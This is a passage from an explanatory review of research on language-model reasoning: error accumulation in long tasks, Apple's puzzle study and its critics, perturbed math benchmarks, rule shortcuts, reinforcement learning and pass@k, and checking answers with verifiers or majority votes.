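steps. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable length ten times greater. LeCun's conclusion still holds in the limit, since any fixed rate of unrepaired errors will eventually ruin a long enough task. How long that takes depends on the error rate and the rate of repair, which only experiments can measure.

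### Errors that lead to more errors

To measure execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed, and it did not have to plan because the words it received determined which numbers to add.

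All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, except the two smallest, were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns without an error than smaller ones, although the task needed no more knowledge than the small ones had.

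Accuracy also declined as the task went on. To test whether this was only because the text was getting longer, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, though it dropped little in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with another error.

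The errors of these models were therefore dependent in a way that makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. The Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, which may explain the difference. Deleting the history reduced the effect in models without reasoning, which supports this second explanation.

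### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of how models fail on long sequences of steps is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple released in June 2025. They chose four puzzles whose size they could vary and whose solutions models were less likely to have memorised than those of published mathematics tests.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
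| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one free space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

The researchers mainly compared models with and without reasoning, testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator carried out the listed moves and accepted any legal route to the goal.

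On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. In its chains of thought, Claude often found the solution to an easy puzzle early and then explored wrong ones. It found solutions to harder puzzles late, and never found any for the hardest.

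In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. A constant error rate per move would produce such a sudden failure even if the models could still apply the right method. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. A model that solves one size 90 per cent of the time would solve the next five sizes 81, 66, 43, 19 and 3 per cent of the time. R1 solved 18.2 per cent of its attempts with eight disks, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3 per cent per move. At that rate it would solve nine disks about 3 per cent of the time, and its accuracy did collapse at nine.

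Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and typically made its first error around the fourth move. Farajtabar and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. The decline was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

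The researchers also put the recursive Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to execute it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Sinha and colleagues take the Apple results as evidence of errors in execution, since the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong. Farajtabar and colleagues count following logical steps as part of reasoning, so they see the same failure as a limit on reasoning.

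The models may have already learned the Hanoi algorithm, in which case supplying it would add little. Farajtabar and colleagues answer that the same thing happened in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the procedure they supplied there tries each possible move and goes back when it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to search, so this result is weaker evidence about execution than the Hanoi result.

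### Objections and repeated tests

The most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and later said he had intended the paper as obvious satire (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The paper's objections still have to be judged on their merits, and one was plainly correct.

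That objection concerned River Crossing. The researchers had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These puzzles have no solution, so the models scored zero on them. The current version of the Apple study includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The researchers point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though these puzzles can be solved.

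Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of space or had chosen to stop. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. Farajtabar and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The token limit can't explain the failures with eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have. But in the eight-disk puzzles, the models typically made their first wrong move after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. Stopping early would leave the list unfinished, but it wouldn't cause an illegal move near the beginning.

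His last main objection was that the models had to list every move instead of writing a program. When he asked for a Lua function that solves 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Farajtabar and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The two results are compatible, because a model can know a procedure well enough to write it as code, which is enough for someone who needs the puzzle solved, and still be unable to follow it for 255 moves.

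In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the limit on output, they asked for a fixed number of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule. The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's structure, not the length of the answer. Their test rules out a shortage of output space, but accumulating errors could still explain the failure, because dividing the moves among several requests doesn't make each move more accurate.

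Results on River Crossing were very different when all the puzzles were solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. When the boat holds four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time without ever separating an actor from their agent. The long puzzle only requires repeating two easy moves, so a model can solve it and still fail on the much shorter ones, which have few solutions and require careful search.

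### What newer models can do

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in how developers trained older models. He claimed that models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the problem, and thought it would be interesting to repeat the tests. He cited no measurements in the article. Kambhampati instead thinks that Apple's researchers exposed a limit on how many steps a model has learned to follow. In his view, newer models have raised this limit unevenly, mostly without learning the underlying algorithms.

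Testing Bubeck's claim would require running GPT-5.5 or a later model on the same puzzles at increasing sizes. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, but their newest models were GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They used nine kinds of puzzle, including Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and checked every solution with programs. Accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent once a puzzle passed a certain size.

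Their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of moves, predicts abrupt failure for any system that makes occasional slips, even one using the right algorithm. So abrupt failure on this puzzle need not be a sign that the models rely on fragile rules of thumb. They interpret it that way because they expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually.

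In a version of their addition task, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not manage more than six words. With reasoning, the longest lists were 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

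If errors were independent, these figures would correspond to one error in about 540 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in about 9,750 for GPT-5. At that rate, GPT-5 would solve the ten-disk puzzle nine times out of ten if a Hanoi move were as easy as an addition. A Hanoi move may be harder, because each one depends on the position that the last one left, while numbers can be added in any order and partly in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Still, an error rate this low, like the valid plans of more than 500 actions that frontier models wrote, is evidence against any fixed limit of a hundred or so steps. It makes Bubeck's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

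### Pushing one box down a corridor

Smaller models can fail at much shorter lengths. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is normally hard because a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes this difficulty by using straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and each appears in four orientations.

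GPT-5-mini, GPT-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 became consistently less accurate when the solution took more than about 25 moves, and all three failed on long corridors. Monti and colleagues suggest that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead, even though a corridor requires hardly any planning and they attribute most of the errors to miscounting. The model has to read the corridor's length from a row of identical characters and then write exactly that many moves, so one extra move makes the answer wrong.

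They also let GPT-5-mini use a classical planner. The model had to describe the corridor in PDDL, the planner found the moves, and the model could try again after an error. Accuracy declined more slowly as corridors got longer but improved only modestly overall. The PDDL contained syntax errors only seven times in 320 runs. In most of the other failures, the syntax was correct but the PDDL described the wrong corridor, often a shorter one, so the planner returned a valid plan for the wrong puzzle. Vertical corridors, in which every square is on a new line, were especially difficult for the model.

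Monti and colleagues regard the corridors mainly as a sanity check and note that other ways of presenting the map, such as numbered rows and columns, might help. Their results are better evidence of a weakness in reading and counting than of a 25-move limit on planning. Unlike in Apple's study, the models wrote steadily more as the corridors got longer, and on long corridors they often repeated the same step until they ran out of tokens. The drop in the amount of reasoning that Apple reported therefore doesn't always accompany failure on long tasks, even for R1, which was in both studies.

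### A million moves by voting

A system of many model calls can be much more reliable than a single call. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues presented one such system, MAKER, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model without reasoning training. A single run would need an error rate of at most one in about 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake.

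MAKER divides the task into single moves and uses fresh model calls for each one. It samples each move several times and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of any other. It also discards answers that are unusually long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong.

The effect of the voting can be calculated. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, there is a mirror image in which right and wrong change places and the wrong answer wins. The mirror image is less probable by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, so the right answer wins with probability

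1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in a million moves, which gives a 34 per cent chance of finishing 20 disks without error. With p = 0.999, it wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. Both cases take just over three calls per move. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over whole answers hardly increased the length of task their models could complete. Voting on each step works better because it removes errors before later steps can build on them.

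Cognizant (2025), whose AI Lab developed MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin, presents the result as a change in how the work is structured, not in how the models think. The researchers supplied that structure by choosing the division into single moves, the voting rule and the filter for suspicious answers, and they also chose a puzzle that divides neatly into small steps. MAKER is strong evidence that an unreliable model can execute a procedure reliably, but not that the model could have organised the work itself. A recursive program would produce the same moves almost immediately and at almost no cost, so the method is useful in practice only for steps that nobody can program.

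*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, describes the voting as stochastic redundancy and contrasts it with a deterministic logical check. Repeating a question helps only if the model usually gets it right and its errors vary from one call to the next. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time at some position and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct move to 23 per cent.

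## Whether correct answers come from general methods or familiar patterns

MAKER's designers chose the procedure that produced its million correct moves, so the method is known. When a model works alone, a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. Suppose a program gives correct directions from a station to a museum. It may have searched a street map, which is a general method. It may also have recalled a stored route or followed a rule of thumb that happens to work for this museum, such as heading for the river. The directions are the same in all three cases. The difference appears only when something changes, such as a street closing.

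Replacing the names in a planning problem with random ones does not change how a classical planner searches, but it can cause a language model to make mistakes. Researchers therefore also reword ordinary problems without changing their logic and test whether a model still solves them.

### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular test of school arithmetic word problems. Its questions are public, so models may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They filled in each template in 50 ways, creating 50 versions of the 100-question test that all require the same steps.

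The researchers also made the questions longer. One asks for the price of a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longer versions add a third rate and then a discount on large bills. In a final variation, the researchers added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

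The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

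Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers did. Harder arithmetic explains little of the drop in accuracy, since Gemma 2 9B got 98.3 per cent of its equations right on the new questions, compared with 98.9 per cent on the original ones.

The irrelevant clause caused the largest drops. Some models did no better with eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, although some weaker models improved a lot. School problems rarely contain unneeded numbers, so using every number is a shortcut that usually works. A few of the altered questions are open to interpretation, though the kiwi question is not. In one of the ambiguous questions, shoppers plan to donate part of the bread they buy, and both o1 models left the donated loaves out of a price comparison, which a person might also do.

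The small drops from new names and numbers are much weaker evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise that a model's score varied between the 50 versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, but chance alone would produce this much variation. If a model has an independent 79 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and Gemma's was 3. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the score on the original questions is itself uncertain, and that a test allowing for this finds no significant drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept the calculation but not the assumption behind it. They think a system that has understood a question should get every version of it right. But a pupil can understand a method and still make a slip in one sum out of twenty.

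All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may not show the same drops. Among the five in the table, o1-preview had the smallest drop when the irrelevant clause was added. In a more recent planning test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks with random names as with ordinary ones. That test changed only the names and added no misleading information.

### Models that knew only two operations

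Outsiders don't know what text a commercial model was trained on, so they can't be sure an altered problem is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this uncertainty by training models from scratch on invented puzzles with strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each puzzle consists of two operations to apply in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

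The models solved every test puzzle when they had trained on the same pair of operations. When the pair was new but both operations had appeared in other pairs, they fully solved only 0.01 per cent of the puzzles. The intermediate strings show that models trained on every pair except the alphabet shift applied twice always did the first shift correctly but then almost always gave a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models continuing with the most similar pair from training. Starting from ABCD, such a model would write NOPQ and then OPQN, moving the first letter to the end instead of shifting the alphabet again.

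The opposite also happened when models were trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other. The operations give the same result in either order, and the models got every answer right but never wrote the correct intermediate string. Anyone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models had learned the new order.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to reach four. However, they quickly learned a missing pair when it made up only about 0.015 per cent of further training data. They had evidently learned much of what they needed, but did not combine it without an example.

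Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and saw the same trends when they trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B further on the puzzles. This addresses the objection that results from very small models may not apply to large ones. The narrowness of the training is a more serious problem than the size of the models. Training on only three pairs of operations does little to make a model learn each operation as a separate part, whereas ordinary text shows the same operation in many combinations. The two larger models had already been trained on ordinary text, but they too learned these puzzles from narrow data.

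Zhao and colleagues also cite a Gemini model that correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. A reporter asked GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question for The Decoder's article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and both answered correctly. This informal test covered only one question, but it shows how quickly a single example can become outdated.

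The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2B · TV + (a term that shrinks as the training data grow)

where B is the largest possible error on one problem. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if training and test problems come from the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. This inequality allows more errors on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict them. When TV is 1, it permits any error rate, including zero. A correct addition program makes no errors on sums that nobody tried while writing it. The case for the "mirage" therefore rests on the experiments, and mainly concerns models with narrow training.

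### Correct grids from unintended rules

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to solve puzzles with coloured grids and state the rule behind each answer (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the main comparison, the models received the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and could run Python code. OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 73 per cent for people in an earlier study.

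In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the numbers that appear least often, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which numbers happened to stand for the colours. About 27 per cent of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's.

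The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because people saw pictures, which contain no numbers to exploit, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with correct grids. A written rule may also differ from whatever produced the grid, though the two agreed in more than 90 per cent of the cases the researchers examined. When each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category every time for only a little over half of the puzzles the researchers could compare. Some models may therefore have both the intended rule and a shortcut available for the same puzzle, and use either one depending on the run.

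Accuracy can also understate what a model has worked out. When o3 received the grids as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models.

### A catalogue of failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many other cases in which models fail at apparently simple reasoning, and divides the failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from a model's design or training and affect many tasks. Application-specific failures occur in one field, such as physical reasoning. Robustness failures occur when the result changes after a small edit that preserves the logic, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or renaming the variables in a program.

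Some basic failures are hard to explain if models use a general method. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. A database can look up the same record by either A or B. Models can also fail to combine two facts even when they can recall each one separately.

In arithmetic, models have found the first digit of a result correctly but failed to find the last. In multiplication, the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it is the easiest digit to find with the school method. The first digit is easier for a system that estimates the size of the result. The pattern of errors is therefore better evidence about the method than the number of errors.

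Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, presents the review by Song and colleagues as evidence that language models are the wrong approach. Song and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They say they don't aim to settle whether models reason as people do, and they discuss ways to reduce many of the failures. Much of the work they cite tested models from 2025 or earlier. Because the review covers only failures, it also can't show how often models succeed. Song and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent collection of known failures and regularly testing the latest models on it to see which failures persist.

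### Problems without a published solution

The strongest evidence against simple recall comes from mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers choose new problems each year, so contestants can't look up the answers, although many of the problems can be solved with techniques from earlier contests. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several areas of mathematics.

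OpenAI's result of May 2026 goes further because it concerns an open research problem, so the model could not have found a finished solution in its training data. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta, OpenAI's model solved it in one attempt. Bubeck says it worked without Lean, the proof checker used by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. Kambhampati replied "We are in wondrous times" when Quanta asked him about the result, and did not dispute it.

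The result rules out recall of a complete answer, but the model may still have assembled its proof from familiar techniques. Mathematicians do this too, and finding a combination that works can be the hard part of a proof. The result is strong evidence that a model can go beyond its stored examples, but one success doesn't show how often it would succeed on other problems, or whether it would avoid mistakes like the one about the kiwis.

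### Whether reinforcement learning adds methods

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has clearly improved results in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models new methods or only makes them use existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

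pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 5 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After training, it solves A in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 3 to 30 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is about 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the trained model.

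Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models from the Qwen and Llama families, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

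Lucky guesses don't explain the original models' success. To count as correct, a program has to pass a set of tests, which a guess would almost never do. The researchers also read the chains of thought for 25 hard school problems that one original model had rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them. For two contest problems, they showed that the original model was fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions.

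Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't give models fundamentally new ways of reasoning. By contrast, training a smaller model on reasoning chains written by a stronger one raised its pass@k for both few and many attempts. They take this as evidence that the smaller model learned new methods.

These measurements are compatible with a more favourable view of reinforcement learning. A model that finds a solution once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct, so making that solution likely is a large practical gain. The distinction between new and existing methods also becomes less clear when a solution has many steps. If a solution needs ten steps and the original model gets each right one time in ten, it would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent,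 the model succeeds in 35 per cent of attempts without having learned any step it could not already take. Pass@k, measured with any practical number of attempts, would make this look like a new ability.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given enough attempts, and they leave open whether much more reinforcement learning could take a model beyond its starting point. They also suggest that models may need better ways of exploring, or many rounds of interaction with an environment. Their results cover fairly small open models trained with the methods of early 2025 and don't show what happened in the training of GPT-5 or its successors.

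### Retrieval, rules of thumb and mixed methods

Kambhampati calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that this is between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model has learned from a vast number of worked examples and produces text that resembles their steps. The tokens it writes before its answer help it find something useful, much as mumbling related words can help a person remember a name. Models' improvement in mathematics and programming fits this account, because developers can check answers in those fields and reward the imitations that turn out to be correct.

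He also argues that language models are unlikely to describe their reasoning step by step before answering, because this would be much harder for them than guessing the answer. Describing the steps isn't much harder than guessing for every problem, since some problems need more successive operations than one forward pass allows.

Melanie Mitchell argues that AI models may develop enormous "bags of heuristics", or collections of narrow rules of thumb, instead of compact models of how something works, according to Mims's Wall Street Journal column *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'*. Some studies have found that language models use separate rules to multiply numbers in different ranges, for example one set for numbers from 200 to 210.

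Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and his colleagues trained a model on millions of turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan. It gave usable directions between any two points with 99 per cent accuracy, but the street map they reconstructed from its behaviour contained impossible routes, including some that jumped over Central Park. When they blocked 1 per cent of the streets, its performance fell sharply. A* could handle the same closures by searching again on a map without the blocked streets. The experiment shows that near-perfect results can come from a poor map, but the model had learned only from directions, so it does not show that every language model has a poor map.

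Approximate retrieval and a collection of narrow rules should lead to different mistakes. Retrieval should work less well as a problem becomes less like anything in the training data. Narrow rules may give the right answer for one number and the wrong one for the next, even though both are equally familiar.

Models could be reasoning under either account. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, which doesn't exclude remembering some of the steps. Someone multiplying large numbers on paper recalls that 7 × 8 = 56, and a classical planner uses a heuristic to decide where to search first. If combining logical steps with recall or heuristics counts as reasoning in people and planners, it can also count in language models, provided they do it correctly on problems they have not seen. A model may do this in mathematics and fail elsewhere. Tal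 Linzen of New York University and Google told Quanta that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

### Observations that would tell them apart

A useful test would be to run every version of a question many times. Suppose a model averages 95 per cent over 20 versions that differ only in names and numbers. If it succeeds in about 95 per cent of the runs on each version, its errors are occasional slips that don't depend on the names and numbers. If it always solves 19 versions and never solves the twentieth, something about that version causes the failure. A single run per version can't distinguish these cases, and the GSM-Symbolic experiments mostly used greedy decoding, which gives one fixed answer to each question.

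Researchers could also change a rule of the problem, as Vafa's team did by blocking streets. They would need to compare results with a problem that follows the original rules and takes as many steps, because otherwise a drop in accuracy might only mean that the changed problem is harder. A system with a general method should do about equally well on both once it has read the new rule. One that relies on stored solutions or narrow rules should do worse on the changed problem, especially if it keeps giving the answer the old rule requires.

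Mirzadeh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models do better on material that appears more often in their training data. This is consistent with either approximate retrieval or a general method, since practice also helps people learn general methods. The most direct test of approximate retrieval would be to remove every worked example of some type of problem from the training data and train the model again. If the model could still solve such problems, retrieval of similar solutions could not explain the ability. This experiment would be very expensive for a large model.

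Researchers could test whether a model relies on a bag of heuristics, a collection of narrow rules, by switching off individual components of its network. If switching off one component damages multiplication only for numbers between 200 and 210, the model has a narrow rule for that range. If the same components matter for all numbers, and still matter when the names in a problem change or the problem gets longer, a general procedure is more likely. Outside researchers can test commercial models with altered questions, but only the developers of the strongest ones can inspect the network or retrain it on different data.

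## Checking answers, and joining language models to solvers

Someone who only needs a correct answer doesn't have to know how a model found it if something else can check it. With a checker, even a model that is usually wrong can be useful, because it can try again after a wrong answer. Most systems that join language models to planners, simulators or proof checkers rely on this kind of checking.

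### Trying until a checker accepts

In generate-and-test, a model proposes answers until a checker accepts one. Suppose the checker is a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer, and that it also accepts every right one. If each attempt is independent and right with probability p, then k attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.1 and k = 20, this is about 0.88. The formula is the same as for pass@k, but here the verifier also picks out the right attempt.

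Suppose a less reliable checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, about 100 are right and 900 are wrong, so it accepts about 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones. Only a third of the answers it accepts are right. Making more attempts raises the chance that the checker accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. On a harder problem, where only 1 per cent of attempts are right (p = 0.01), only about 4 per cent of accepted answers would be right.

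Rejecting right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. With p = 0.1, a system whose checker rejects 10 per cent of right answers but never accepts a wrong one still finds a right answer within 20 attempts in 85 per cent of cases.

Even a perfect verifier can't help with a problem that the model never solves. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.2 on half the problems in a test and zero on the other half, the average is still 0.1, but 20 attempts per problem solve only about 49 per cent of them. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 102 Blocksworld tasks and had it start afresh whenever a validator rejected its plan. It solved 65 tasks within the three-minute limit, with a median of 2 attempts, and ran out of time on the other 37 after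 a median of 15.

### Whether models can check their own work

Many questions have no program that can check their answers, so researchers hoped that models could find and correct their own mistakes. Checking an answer often looks easier than finding one. For example, checking a plan takes one pass through its actions, but finding it may take a long search.

Language models did poorly in early tests of correcting their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on colouring the nodes of a graph so that linked nodes had different colours. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own colourings and tried again, its final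 score fell because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that checking need not be easier than solving for a system that retrieves approximate matches, because the amount of computation a problem requires doesn't affect retrieval.

Newer models check answers better, though not reliably. In the Monash University study of planning skills, Qwen3.5-27B correctly located the first impossible action in 93 per cent of sequences when it wrote a chain of thought. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's criticism improves the final result. Their system translates a problem from English into PDDL, has a classical planner solve it, and then uses a language model as a critic to compare the plan with the English description. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an openly available model, the system solved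 95 of 106 problems with this critic and 73 without it.

The critic's benefit varied between problems and between models. With it, the system solved 16 more problems in a puzzle about moving rings between pegs and eight more in a satellite domain, but two fewer Tower of Hanoi problems. Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B often missed faults in plans. The experiment isn't a test of pure self-correction, because the planner had already turned the translation into concrete actions, and a missing rule is easier to notice when a plan pulls a ring out from under another one.

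In a second experiment by Göbel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own progress poorly. It abandoned six tasks as unsolvable, though it had found valid plans for four of them when it wrote whole plans and retried after each failure.

### Majority voting

When no checker is available, one can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. If there are only two possible answers and the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85 per cent. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, these figures fall to 32 and 15 per cent.

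When there are many possible answers, the right one can win a vote with less than half the votes, provided that no wrong answer is more common. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10 per cent of its attempts and makes the same mistake in 30 per cent. In 20 attempts, the right answer appears about twice and the mistake about six times, so voting usually selects the mistake. A sound verifier would find the right answer whenever it appeared at least once in the 20 attempts, which happens in 88 per cent of cases.

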